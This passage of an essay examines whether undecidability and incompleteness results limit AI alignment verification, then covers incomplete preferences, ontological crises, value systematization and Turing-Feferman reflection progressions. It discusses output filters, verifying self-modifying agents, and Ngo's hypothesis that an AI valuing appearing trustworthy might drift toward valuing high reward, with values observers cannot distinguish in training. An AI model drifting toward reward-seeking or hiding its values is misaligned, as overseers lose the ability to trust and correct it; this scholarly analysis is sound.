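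*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which Hasan credits as a key inspiration, considers filters meant to block unacceptable requests to a chatbot and concludes that some harmful requests will evade any policy. But the unprovable truth in the proof is again about length: "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". A filter can classify a request as unacceptable without establishing this, and one that blocked everything would stop all unacceptable requests in spite of Chaitin's theorem. A useful filter must also let harmless requests through, which is much harder, and people do get around existing filters. But this has to do with the ambiguity of language and the quality of the filters, not with Chaitin's theorem.

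### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is more relevant to AI systems because it is about what programs do. It covers properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, once someone has defined "harmful" exactly. The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines of code", because that concerns the program's text, and a computer can check it by counting the lines.

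Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the theorem by constructing, for any verifier, a program that it fails to classify correctly. They assume that people have already specified the goal as a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. The verifier is supposed to read any program's code and determine whether the judge would approve all of that program's outputs.

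1. Write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and has access to its own code.
2. The program runs the verifier on that code.
3. If the verifier answers "aligned", the program produces an output that the judge rejects.
4. If the verifier answers "misaligned", the program produces only outputs that the judge approves.

The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every program. The goal in this argument has no gaps, because the judge evaluates every output. Melo and colleagues treat choosing a good judge as a separate problem.

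Melo and colleagues emphasise that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can avoid the difficulty by choosing designs that they know how to verify. For instance, they can run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a harmless default that the judge approves. The combined system is then aligned with the judge whatever the original program computes, as long as both always halt. In Melo and colleagues' example, a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If a final step forces every answer into the range from 0 to 1, the program will never report a probability of 3, even if we do not understand the rest of it.

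Arguments from the halting problem can be answered in the same way. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from it that artificial agents cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search forever. But Turing proved only that no single method can determine this for every program. If we give a program that makes moral decisions a time limit, we can prove that it always halts.

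Verifying a particular design can still be very hard. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of steps on inputs of a fixed size, so in principle one could test them on every possible input, but even 300-bit inputs give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results showing that there is probably no fast method that always works, even for simple properties of common networks. It also reports a proof by Agarwal (2026) that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a system's behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

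*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita 2026) draws the most sweeping conclusion, that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can check a single finite system, but replies to Melo and colleagues that an AI system that rewrites itself may become a different system. He infers his conclusion from a proof about rules of self-modification that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under certain further conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will change its safety.

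The proof does not support this, because it is about all programs, and we may still be able to prove that a particular system stays safe. Suppose an agent repeatedly rewrites itself but never changes the filter that checks its outputs. Each version can do something new, and we can prove in advance that all of them are safe by the filter's standard. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that an agent that cannot change its filter is not fully general. But then his conclusion depends on how we define "general", and many people would accept a system with this restriction.

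He also argues that any framework adequate for verifying such systems will leave some safe ones without a proof of safety, and here Gödel's theorem does apply. Let F be the theory in which engineers prove their programs safe. One program prints "hello" over and over while it searches for a contradiction in F, and does something harmful if it finds one. If F is consistent, the program is harmless, but F cannot prove this, because F would then prove its own consistency. A program that just prints "hello" behaves exactly the same way, and F easily proves it safe.

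Similarly, adding the filter to a program that is already safe changes none of its outputs and makes the program's safety provable. So incompleteness may prevent engineers from verifying a particular piece of code without preventing them from building a verifiable system that does the same thing. Engineers who trust F also have good reason to think the original program is safe, and they can prove it if they add Con(F) to F.

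All of this assumes that people can write a good judge. Großmann doubts that they can, because human values differ, often conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. This objection does not depend on Gödel. Even a narrow goal, such as removing gender bias from a program's word associations, requires people to decide which associations are harmful stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning. In one project, researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". Neither the goal of "removing bias" nor a statement that the goal is consistent would settle that choice.

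## Goals with missing comparisons or outdated concepts

Many goals have gaps for ordinary reasons, even though the arguments from Gödel's theorems do not show that they do. An agent may be unable to rank two options, even as equally good, or it may learn that its goal refers to things that do not exist. Both problems can be solved, but usually in too many ways.

### Gaps and ties

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. She may be indifferent, meaning she thinks they are equally good. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tests this by adding a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar, just as she would prefer eleven dollars to ten. If she still has no preference, she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap.

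Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. When she is indifferent, she finds each at least as good as the other, and when she has a gap, she finds neither at least as good as the other. Call the egg with the dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A and cannot compare B with either. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A+ and A, while giving A+ a higher number than A.

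An agent has a gap in her preferences when she has compared two options and still has no ranking of them. Not having made the comparison yet is not enough. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, likens preferences to the sums a calculator can work out when needed without storing them all.

Economists who define preferences as dispositions to choose leave no room for missing comparisons, since a person has to pick something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, missing comparisons are easy to find. For example, it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

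Designers of artificial agents often state a goal as a single number, the reward, so any two outcomes can be compared. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that a single number cannot capture the goals of evolved organisms, partly because evolution produces creatures, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no common scale can rank. They may be right about the creatures, but a grasshopper could still have preferences that rank all its own options.

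### Completing an order and completing a theory

A partial order may leave some pairs of options unranked. It never ranks two options both ways, and it is transitive, so if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. A total order is a partial order that ranks every pair. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a total order that keeps all the original rankings.

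With finitely many options, the proof is short. We take an unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y. We then put x and everything above it over y and everything below it. This could contradict an old ranking only if y were already above x, but the pair was unranked. We repeat this until every pair is ranked. For infinite sets, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a total order exists but gives no way to construct it.

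For the egg and the album, there are exactly three strict total orders, listed here from best to worst:

1. A+, A, B
2. A+, B, A
3. B, A+, A

If we allow ties, B can also rank equal with A+ or with A. The old preferences contain only the ranking that all three strict orders share, A+ above A, so they favour none of the three.

Lindenbaum's lemma is the counterpart for theories. Every consistent theory T has a consistent, complete extension. We can construct one by listing all the sentences of T's language and going through them in order, adding each sentence if it is consistent with everything accepted so far and adding its negation otherwise. The result is complete because it includes every sentence or its negation. It is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the additions, so the contradiction would have shown up at some finite stage.

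As with preferences, T proves exactly the sentences that all its completions share, and the order of the list determines which completion we get. If we start from PA and Con(PA) comes first, the completion contains Con(PA). If not-Con(PA) comes first, the completion contains that instead and is unsound.

No computer can carry out this construction for PA, because each step requires knowing whether a sentence is consistent with the earlier ones, and no algorithm can always determine that. No other method would work either, since by the first incompleteness theorem a computer cannot list the axioms of any complete and consistent extension of PA. The completion exists, but nobody could use it to check proofs.

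Preferences are much easier to complete. Even if the list of options never ends, a computer can place them one at a time, as long as it can compute how the old preferences rank any given pair. It puts each new option above everything the old preferences rank below it and below everything they rank above it. There is always room, because if x is below the new option and y is above it, then x was already below y by transitivity.

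However, not all preferences can be completed. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, cites Bossert and Suzumura's result that preferences have a complete and transitive extension if and only if they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. An agent has such a cycle if, for example, it prefers A+ to A but finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+. Petersen calls an agent that meets the condition "Suzumura consistent", and the condition plays the same role here as logical consistency does in Lindenbaum's lemma.

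### Must a rational agent fill its gaps?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the missing comparisons without violating other requirements, such as transitivity. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires preferences to be actually complete, because gaps can lead an agent into a sure loss.

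In the simplest case, our collector has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she does not prefer what she has. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar for nothing. A careful person would foresee this and refuse the first swap, so Gustafsson constructs a longer sequence in which being careful causes the loss. Suppose she has the egg and two dollars, and knows that she will receive these offers in turn, with the sequence ending as soon as she accepts one:

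1. the egg and one dollar
2. the egg
3. the album and one dollar
4. the album

Suppose also that adding a dollar or two to the egg or the album never makes her prefer it to the other. She reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she might take the album alone, so at the third it is safer to take the album with a dollar. At the second she would therefore be choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and might pick the egg. So refusing the first offer could leave her with just the egg, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg with a dollar. She accepts, and ends up a dollar poorer than if she had refused every offer.

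Thornley replies that she can adopt a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the album with a dollar, she will not take the album alone, so she can safely refuse all four offers. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson objects that refused offers are sunk costs, and that only the options still open should affect her choice. This is a good objection to someone who lets past offers override her preferences. But when she has no preference between the remaining options, she has to pick one, and it is not irrational to pick in a way that protects her from losses.

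Petersen turns this reply into a general rule for choosing among plans, and proves that an agent who follows it avoids such losses even under uncertainty. Petersen also argues that the agent's choices do not gradually complete its preferences, using the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and has not come to prefer it.

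In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has an incentive to rewrite itself. They imagine two people sharing a pizza, who swap toppings only when both prefer the new one. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and the other ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and cannot compare anchovy with either, which is the same pattern as A+, A and B. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

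They would do better to agree in advance that each will give up a veto with a certain probability. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. When both give up their vetoes, they rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. This gives them a reason to adopt one of the three orders, but it depends on which swaps they expect to be offered and on whether they refuse every swap that isn't an immediate improvement. An agent that follows Petersen's rule can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni, so it needs no such agreement. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which completion an agent with many missing comparisons would adopt, and describe what remains as a bargaining problem.

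Gaps also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one gamble pays the egg on heads and the album on tails, while another pays the album and a dollar on heads and the egg and a dollar on tails. The second gamble gives the collector the same chance of each prize, plus a dollar. Yet however the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two gambles would pay. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the second gamble, but others think she need not.

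*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a related conflict between two principles. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix each with the same third gamble. Negative Dominance requires that anyone who prefers one gamble to another also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Someone whose preferences have gaps across a wide enough range of options cannot satisfy both.

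Some agents may want complete preferences to avoid these drawbacks. But any of the three orders would protect the collector from Gustafsson's sequence of offers, so her wish to avoid losses does not determine where she should rank the album.

### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can start with complete preferences and develop gaps in them when it learns something. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If it adopts a quantum model of the world in which atoms no longer appear, it can't use its goal to determine which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment.

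He proposes a method for models with finitely many states. The agent's actions change the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. The old and new models have different states but share the same actions and observations. The method looks for a translation from new states to old ones and another in the opposite direction. Translations can be uncertain, so a new state may count as 70% one old state and 30% another. To score a pair of translations:

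1. Translate a new state into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do, and translate the prediction back.
3. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same starting from the old model, and also compare what the two models predict the agent will observe.

The best pair has the smallest total mismatch. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it translates into, weighted by the percentages.

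In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for translations from the new squares to the old ones by making small improvements to random starting points. It stopped at several solutions, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. In that solution, each end translates into the same end of the old corridor, the second square into the old second, and the fourth into the old third. The middle square splits about equally between the old second and third. Only the right end gets a utility of 1, so the agent should still go there.

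The old goal did not require this, though it seems sensible. In a corridor of four squares, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" describe the same square, and the utility function was the same for both. With five squares, they describe different squares. De Blanc mentions standing one step short of the right end as a less plausible answer. His method chooses the right end because that best preserves the agent's predictions, which may or may not be what mattered about the old goal. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, his method would make the new middle square worth about half as much as the second, and the old goal does not determine whether it should be.

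Two translations can also fit equally well. Suppose we change the example so that the two ends look the same to the agent, and its moves are "towards the nearer end" and "away from the nearer end". If it is in the exact middle, it goes either way with equal probability. Any translation then has a mirror image with the same score, with one putting the goal at the right end and the other at the left. The labels "left" and "right" cannot break the tie, because de Blanc allows only the structure of the models to count.

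### Replacing many values with a simpler one

Agents may also extend their values by generalising from them. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, suggests that an agent may learn to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. In his clearest example, utilitarians start with moral intuitions like other people's and come to care mainly about welfare, which gives them answers where their intuitions gave none.

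This process can overturn old judgments as well as add new ones, unlike the completions in Szpilrajn's theorem, which only add new ones. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Utilitarians give more weight to simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people find repugnant. In other areas, such as taste in food, people rarely feel a need to systematise their values.

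The same value can develop in different directions, depending on what the agent combines it with. Ngo suggests that an AI system that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, while one that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value getting high reward. He also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. A system that values acquiring resources might end up valuing only money if it then trains only where money is the sole resource. It would behave the same way in that training whichever value it had, so observers could not tell the two apart from its behaviour there.

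All this is a hypothesis about how values might change, and Ngo supports it mainly with examples from human life. Even if it is right, a preference for simplicity does not determine a unique extension. As he points out, how simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses, and agents differ in how much of their old values they would give up for simplicity.

So an agent can easily extend a goal to new cases, but it is hard to find a reason to extend it one way rather than another. Someone who trusts a theory T has a reason to add Con(T) and no comparable reason to add its negation. But the collector's judgment that the egg is better with a dollar than without gives her no reason to rank the album above or below the egg, however much she trusts that judgment.

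## Turing and Feferman: repeating the extension without end

If trusting a theory T is a reason to add Con(T), then trusting the enlarged theory is a reason to add its consistency statement too, and so on. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, studied how far this can go, aiming to "avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem". In 1962, Feferman proved that with stronger additions, every truth of arithmetic is provable at some stage. But finding the right stage for a given truth is at least as hard as finding out that it is true, which greatly limits the result's usefulness.

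### Con(T), local reflection and uniform reflection

Logicians mainly use three additions, which Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic*, defines side by side. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Con(T)**: T does not prove 0=1.
- **Local reflection**: for each sentence φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ".
- **Uniform reflection**: for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)".

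Local reflection, the principle in Löb's theorem, includes Con(T). To see that it is stronger, let φ be the sentence not-Con(T):

1. Local reflection gives "if T proves not-Con(T), then not-Con(T)".
2. It also gives Con(T), so T does not prove not-Con(T).
3. If T does not refute Con(T), then T plus Con(T) is consistent.

So T with local reflection proves that T plus Con(T) is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T plus Con(T) cannot prove this itself if it is consistent. We can repeat the argument with the new consistency statement in place of Con(T), so adding local reflection once lets us prove everything we could prove by adding any finite number of these consistency statements.

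Uniform reflection matters when a theory proves every case of a general claim but not the claim itself. For example, PA proves for each starting number n that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches zero. It also proves that it has such a proof for every n, but it does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that all the sequences reach zero. Local reflection has a separate axiom for each n, and any one proof can use only finitely many of them. Uniform reflection covers every n in a single axiom, so Goodstein's theorem follows immediately.

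### Past the finite stages

Let T0 be PA, let T1 be T0 plus Con(T0), let T2 be T1 plus Con(T1), and so on. Tω comes after all the finite stages and contains all their axioms. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of Tω is already a theorem of some finite stage. Tω proves that each finite stage is consistent, but not that Tω itself is. We can therefore form Tω+1 by adding Con(Tω), and continue through ω+2 and ω+3 to ω+ω, and much later to ω^2 and ω^ω.

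We label these stages with ordinals, which extend ordinary counting past infinitely many steps. Counting down from an ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. Some ordinals, such as ω+1, come directly after another, and there we add to the previous theory. Others, such as ω, have no immediate predecessor, and there we combine all the earlier theories.

At stage ω, the next axiom depends on how Tω is described. Con(Tω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can refer to Tω only through a formula that describes its axioms, or in effect a program that lists them. Two programs can list the same axioms without PA being able to prove that they do, and the two resulting versions of Con(Tω) can then have different consequences. Turing pointed out that two descriptions of stage ω lead to "quite different axioms" at the next stage. For the same reason, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*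 (2025) treats a theory as a formula that defines a set of axioms, so that one set can belong to several theories.

Each stage therefore needs a finite description as well as a place in the order. The standard descriptions are the ordinal notations in a set of whole numbers called O, introduced by the logician Stephen Kleene. It has three rules:

1. The number 0 denotes the ordinal 0.
2. If d denotes an ordinal, then 2^d denotes the next one.
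3. Suppose that e is the code of a program that outputs a notation for each input 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that each output is built up from the one before it. Then 3·5^e denotes the first ordinal after all of theirs.

The numbers 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 thus denote the ordinals from 0 to 5. Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many. One program might output the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another only those for the even numbers. Both programs give a notation for ω. A progression assigns a theory to each notation. It adds to a theory where the second rule applies and combines theories where the third does.

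No algorithm can determine which numbers are notations, as Turing proved for a similar system. If one existed, a program could list all the notations. We could then add up the ordinals they denote and write a notation for an ordinal larger than any on the list, so the list could not have been complete.

### Turing's theorem and its trick

Turing's theorem concerns claims of the form "every n passes this check", where a computer can perform the check for any given n. Con(T) has this form because it is equivalent to the claim that no n codes a proof of 0=1 in T. For an example outside logic, let S be the claim that every power of 3 from 3^1000 onwards has a 7 among its decimal digits. Here n passes the check if 3^(1000+n) contains a 7. Since 3^1000 already has 478 digits, it would be surprising if S were false, but no finite number of checks would prove it.

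Turing showed that for every true claim of this form, some notation for ω+1 has a theory that proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a modern proof. Applied to S, it goes as follows:

1. Write a program with code e that, given n, checks the numbers from 0 to n.
2. If they all pass, the program outputs the usual notation for n.
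3. If any of them fails, it outputs 2^a, where a is the number 3·5^e. The program can do this because there is a standard way to write programs that use their own code.

If S is true, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Then a is a notation for ω, and 2^a is a notation for ω+1. The theory at a has the same axioms as Tω, and the theory at 2^a adds the statement that the theory at a is consistent.

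If S is false, the program outputs 2^a from some point on. The theory at a combines the theories at all the program's outputs, so it includes the theory at 2^a, which has an axiom stating that the theory at a is consistent. The theory at a therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. In this case a is not a genuine notation, because its construction is circular, but the formula that describes the theory's axioms still makes sense.

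This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if S is false, then the theory at a is inconsistent". The theory at 2^a includes PA and an axiom stating that the theory at a is consistent, so it proves S.

Franzén (2003) points out in *Progressions of theories* that the proof of this fact about powers of 3 never uses the infinitely many consistency statements. The construction goes as far as ω+1 only because ω is the first stage at which we can choose an unusual description of the axioms. If we may also describe PA in an unusual way, one step is enough. Let PA* have all the axioms of PA, and also the axiom 0=1 if some power of 3 from 3^1000 onwards lacks a 7. If S is true, PA* has exactly the same axioms as PA. But PA proves that if PA* is consistent, then S is true, so PA plus Con(PA*) proves S.

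Someone who trusts PA has no reason to accept Con(PA*) unless she already believes S. The same is true of the theory at 2^a, since she would have to know S to know that a is a notation. Turing himself wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value", and gave the example of Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. If Fermat's theorem was true, one could prove it at stage ω+1, but only by assuming its truth when choosing the notation.

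Turing had also hoped to measure how deep a theorem is by the earliest ordinal at which it becomes provable. This works only if all notations for an ordinal lead to the same theorems, a property he called invariance. Invariance fails at ω+1. For each true claim of the form "every n passes", some notation for ω+1 gives a theory that proves it. If all notations for ω+1 led to the same theorems, the theory at any one of them would prove every such claim. But that theory is consistent and a computer can list its axioms, so it cannot prove them all. Turing proved more generally that for almost any reasonable system of notations, invariance is incompatible with completeness, the property that every truth of the relevant kind is provable at some notation.

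### Why local reflection is not enough

Turing also wanted to prove more complicated truths, of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check any given x and y. Goodstein's theorem has this form, since for every starting number there is a step at which the sequence reaches zero. Turing used a version of local reflection and expected it to eventually prove all such truths. Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, showed that it does not.

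We can see why by comparing the progression with a fixed set of sentences. Let P consist of PA and all true claims of the form "every n passes this check". No computer could list P, so it is not a theory in the usual sense, but we can still ask what follows from it. Suppose that everything the progression has proved up to some stage T follows from P. The next stage adds the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for each φ, and there are two cases:

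- If T proves φ, then φ follows from P by our assumption, and so does the new axiom.
- If T does not prove φ, then "no n codes a proof of φ in T" is a true claim of the right form, so it belongs to P. The new axiom follows because its "if" part is false.

So repeating local reflection only ever yields consequences of P. According to Frittaion, it can yield all of them, and so can repeating consistency statements alone. Local reflection therefore has no advantage over consistency statements in the long run.

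P does not imply Goodstein's theorem. The number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach zero grows faster than any function that PA can prove computable for every input, and adding true claims of the form "every n passes" does not remove this limit. So no amount of local reflection proves Goodstein's theorem, but one step of uniform reflection does. The argument about P does not apply to uniform reflection because each uniform reflection axiom covers infinitely many sentences, and P may settle each of them without settling the general statement.

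### Feferman's theorem

Feferman proved that if we start with PA and keep adding uniform reflection, then for every true sentence of arithmetic there is an ordinal notation whose theory proves it. A notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) is always enough.

Feferman's proof uses the ω-rule, an infinite rule of inference that allows one to conclude "φ(n) for every n" from the premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. With this rule, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof, though usually an infinite one. Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that a program can always generate such a proof. Uniform reflection can imitate the rule. If a theory proves that an earlier theory proves φ(n) for every n, uniform reflection for the earlier theory yields "φ(n) for every n". Feferman's notations encode these infinite proofs, and they use self-referring programs in a much more intricate way than Turing's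 do.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025), in *Feferman’s Completeness Theorem*, give a simpler proof. They repeat reflection along any ordering of numbers that a program can compute, instead of using Kleene's notations. An ordering is a well-order if it contains no endless descending sequence. The proof has three steps:

1. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, construct a computable ordering that is a well-order exactly when φ is true.
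2. Show that PA proves φ if we add transfinite induction along this ordering. This is the principle that if a property holds of an item whenever it holds of all earlier items, then it holds of every item.
3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, and then once more, proves this induction principle.

For a claim like S, the first step is easy. We place 0, 1, 2 and so on in increasing order as long as every number so far passes the check. If a number fails, we place it and every later number below all the previous ones. The result is the usual order of the whole numbers if S is true, and an order containing an endless descent if S is false. For more complicated sentences, Pakhomov and colleagues arrange finite attempts to describe a counterexample in a tree and turn the tree into a single ordering. If an attempt can be extended forever, the ordering contains an endless descent.

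In the third step, Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem to avoid a circular argument. The natural proof would move up the ordering and show that each theory proves induction as far as the theories before it have reached, but this requires induction along the ordering, which is what they are trying to prove. By Löb's theorem, they can prove their result in PA by proving in PA that if PA proves the result, then the result holds.

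They also determine how many stages are needed, which depends on how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the beginning of a sentence. For example, "For every x there is a y such that for every z ..." has three alternating quantifiers. If a true sentence starts with "for every" and has 2n+1 alternating quantifiers, extending the system along some ordering of length ω^n+1 is enough to prove it. This is close to the best possible, because for each n ≥ 1 there is a true sentence with only 2n alternating quantifiers that can't be proved by extending the system along any ordering of length ω^n or less.

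With Kleene's notations, their bound is ω^(n+1)+1. For claims such as S, n is 0 and the bound is ω+1, as in Turing's theorem. Every sentence has finitely many quantifiers, so every truth of arithmetic is provable before stage ω^ω, much earlier than Feferman's bound.

Pakhomov and colleagues consider the low bound a negative result, because it means that the number of steps needed to prove a sentence does not measure how strong the sentence is. An artificial description can make even a very strong sentence provable early. The number of steps does reflect strength if we allow only natural notations. *Transfinite Progressions* (Franzén 2004) describes a second line of research, due mainly to Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, that starts from a single well-behaved ordering. It has produced precise comparisons between the different reflection principles, but a single ordering of this kind does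 not lead to all the truths of arithmetic.

Feferman's theorem also depends on the logic of the starting theory. PA proves the sentence "every program either halts or never halts" immediately, by the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Heyting arithmetic is PA without this law, and Frittaion discusses repeating uniform reflection from there. For each particular program, some stage proves that it halts or that it never halts. But no stage proves the general sentence, because every theorem of these theories comes with an algorithm, and the algorithm for this sentence would have to solve the halting problem.

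### Recognising a notation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Feferman's theorem, as in Turing's, recognising a suitable notation for proving a sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. We construct the notation from the sentence we want to prove. The same construction applied to its negation gives a number that looks just as valid, but only one of the two numbers is a genuine notation. If we use the wrong one, the resulting theory may be inconsistent.

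The philosopher Stewart Shapiro observed that anyone who could recognise notations, and so decide membership in O, could determine the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. Franzén agrees, but replies that logicians knew this before Feferman's theorem, because questions about arithmetical truth can be translated directly into questions about membership in O. Reflection would therefore add nothing to this ability. Franzén doubts that the completeness theorems have any use in a discussion of what people can know in mathematics.

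Turing distinguished intuition, which produces spontaneous judgments, from ingenuity, which arranges steps so that the remaining judgments are easy. Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed set of rules can replace intuition entirely. Turing hoped only to limit intuition to one kind of judgment, that a given expression is an ordinal notation, and to leave everything else to mechanical rules.

This is a sensible plan for notations that we can understand. We can easily see that the usual notation for ω+ω is genuine without knowing anything about powers of 3. Someone who accepts reflection at each step can use the plan to extend PA without assuming the new theorems in advance. But she can go only as far as she understands ordinals, and the completeness theorems do not show that she will reach any particular truth she wants to settle.

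### Following one path

We could choose a single path through O instead of choosing a notation to suit each truth. Such a path has one notation for every ordinal that has a notation, and each is built up from the earlier ones. Repeating uniform reflection along the whole path can still miss a true claim as simple as "every n passes this check". The logician Richard Zach at first summarised Feferman's result roughly as saying that this process proves every truth. In a message also called *Progressions of theories*, Zach (2003) quotes Franzén's correction and accepts it.

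Feferman and Spector proved this result in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) for paths that meet a certain condition on how they can be defined, and such paths exist. Suppose one of these paths led to every true claim of this form. Each claim would be provable from some stage on, and the condition guarantees a single stage later than all of these. The theory at that stage would prove every such claim. But that theory is consistent and a computer can list its axioms, so it cannot prove them all.

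Kreisel (1972) strengthened the result in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*. If the theories along such a path settle every case of a yes-or-no question about numbers, an algorithm can already answer the question. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so there is some program for which no theory on the path settles whether it halts. That program never halts, because if it did, the steps of its computation would give a proof in PA that it halts.

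The limitation is easier to see if a program lists the notations we use. A second program can then list all the axioms of the theories at those notations, and together these axioms form one theory. If PA is sound, this theory is consistent, so it is incomplete and does not prove its own consistency. Lucas made the same point about a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences by a fixed rule.

We can continue by adding the consistency statement of the combined theory, but this step was not on the program's list. If we write a new program that includes it, the same argument applies to that program. No program can list an entire path through O, because we could use the list to construct a notation for a still larger ordinal. So anyone who extends a theory by a rule fixed in advance gets, at best, the theorems of one larger incomplete theory.

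### Starting from a false theory

If the axioms of the starting theory are true, everything provable at any genuine notation is true. Each step adds only statements that an earlier theory's theorems are true, and these statements are correct if that theory is sound. Turing therefore thought it would be "most unsound" to base mathematics on a progression that started from a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, because he did not know whether all the arithmetical theorems of that system were true.

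Adding the true statement that a theory is consistent can make the theory contradictory. This happens with U, the theory PA plus not-Con(PA). PA proves "if Con(U), then Con(PA)", and not-Con(PA) is an axiom of U, so U proves not-Con(U), although U is consistent. Someone who trusted U would already have accepted a proof that her theory is inconsistent. If she then reasoned that true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, and added Con(U), the resulting theory would prove everything.

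Here the contradiction at least shows that something is wrong, but with weaker additions, a false axiom may never lead to a contradiction. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that some Goodstein sequence never reaches zero. We can then repeat consistency statements or local reflection through all the genuine notations without reaching a contradiction. By the argument about P, these additions yield only what follows from the starting theory and the true claims in P, and P does not imply Goodstein's theorem. Uniform reflection leads to a contradiction in one step, because it proves Goodstein's theorem.

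Even uniform reflection can leave a false axiom undetected through many stages. Suppose that ZFC is consistent, and that we start from PA plus the false axiom not-Con(ZFC). If adding uniform reflection to this theory led to a contradiction, then PA with uniform reflection for PA would prove Con(ZFC). But ZFC proves everything that PA with uniform reflection proves, so ZFC would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The same argument applies at every later stage whose notation ZFC can prove to be genuine. The theories at all these stages are therefore consistent, even though they prove the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.

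## Whether accepting a theory commits one to more than it proves

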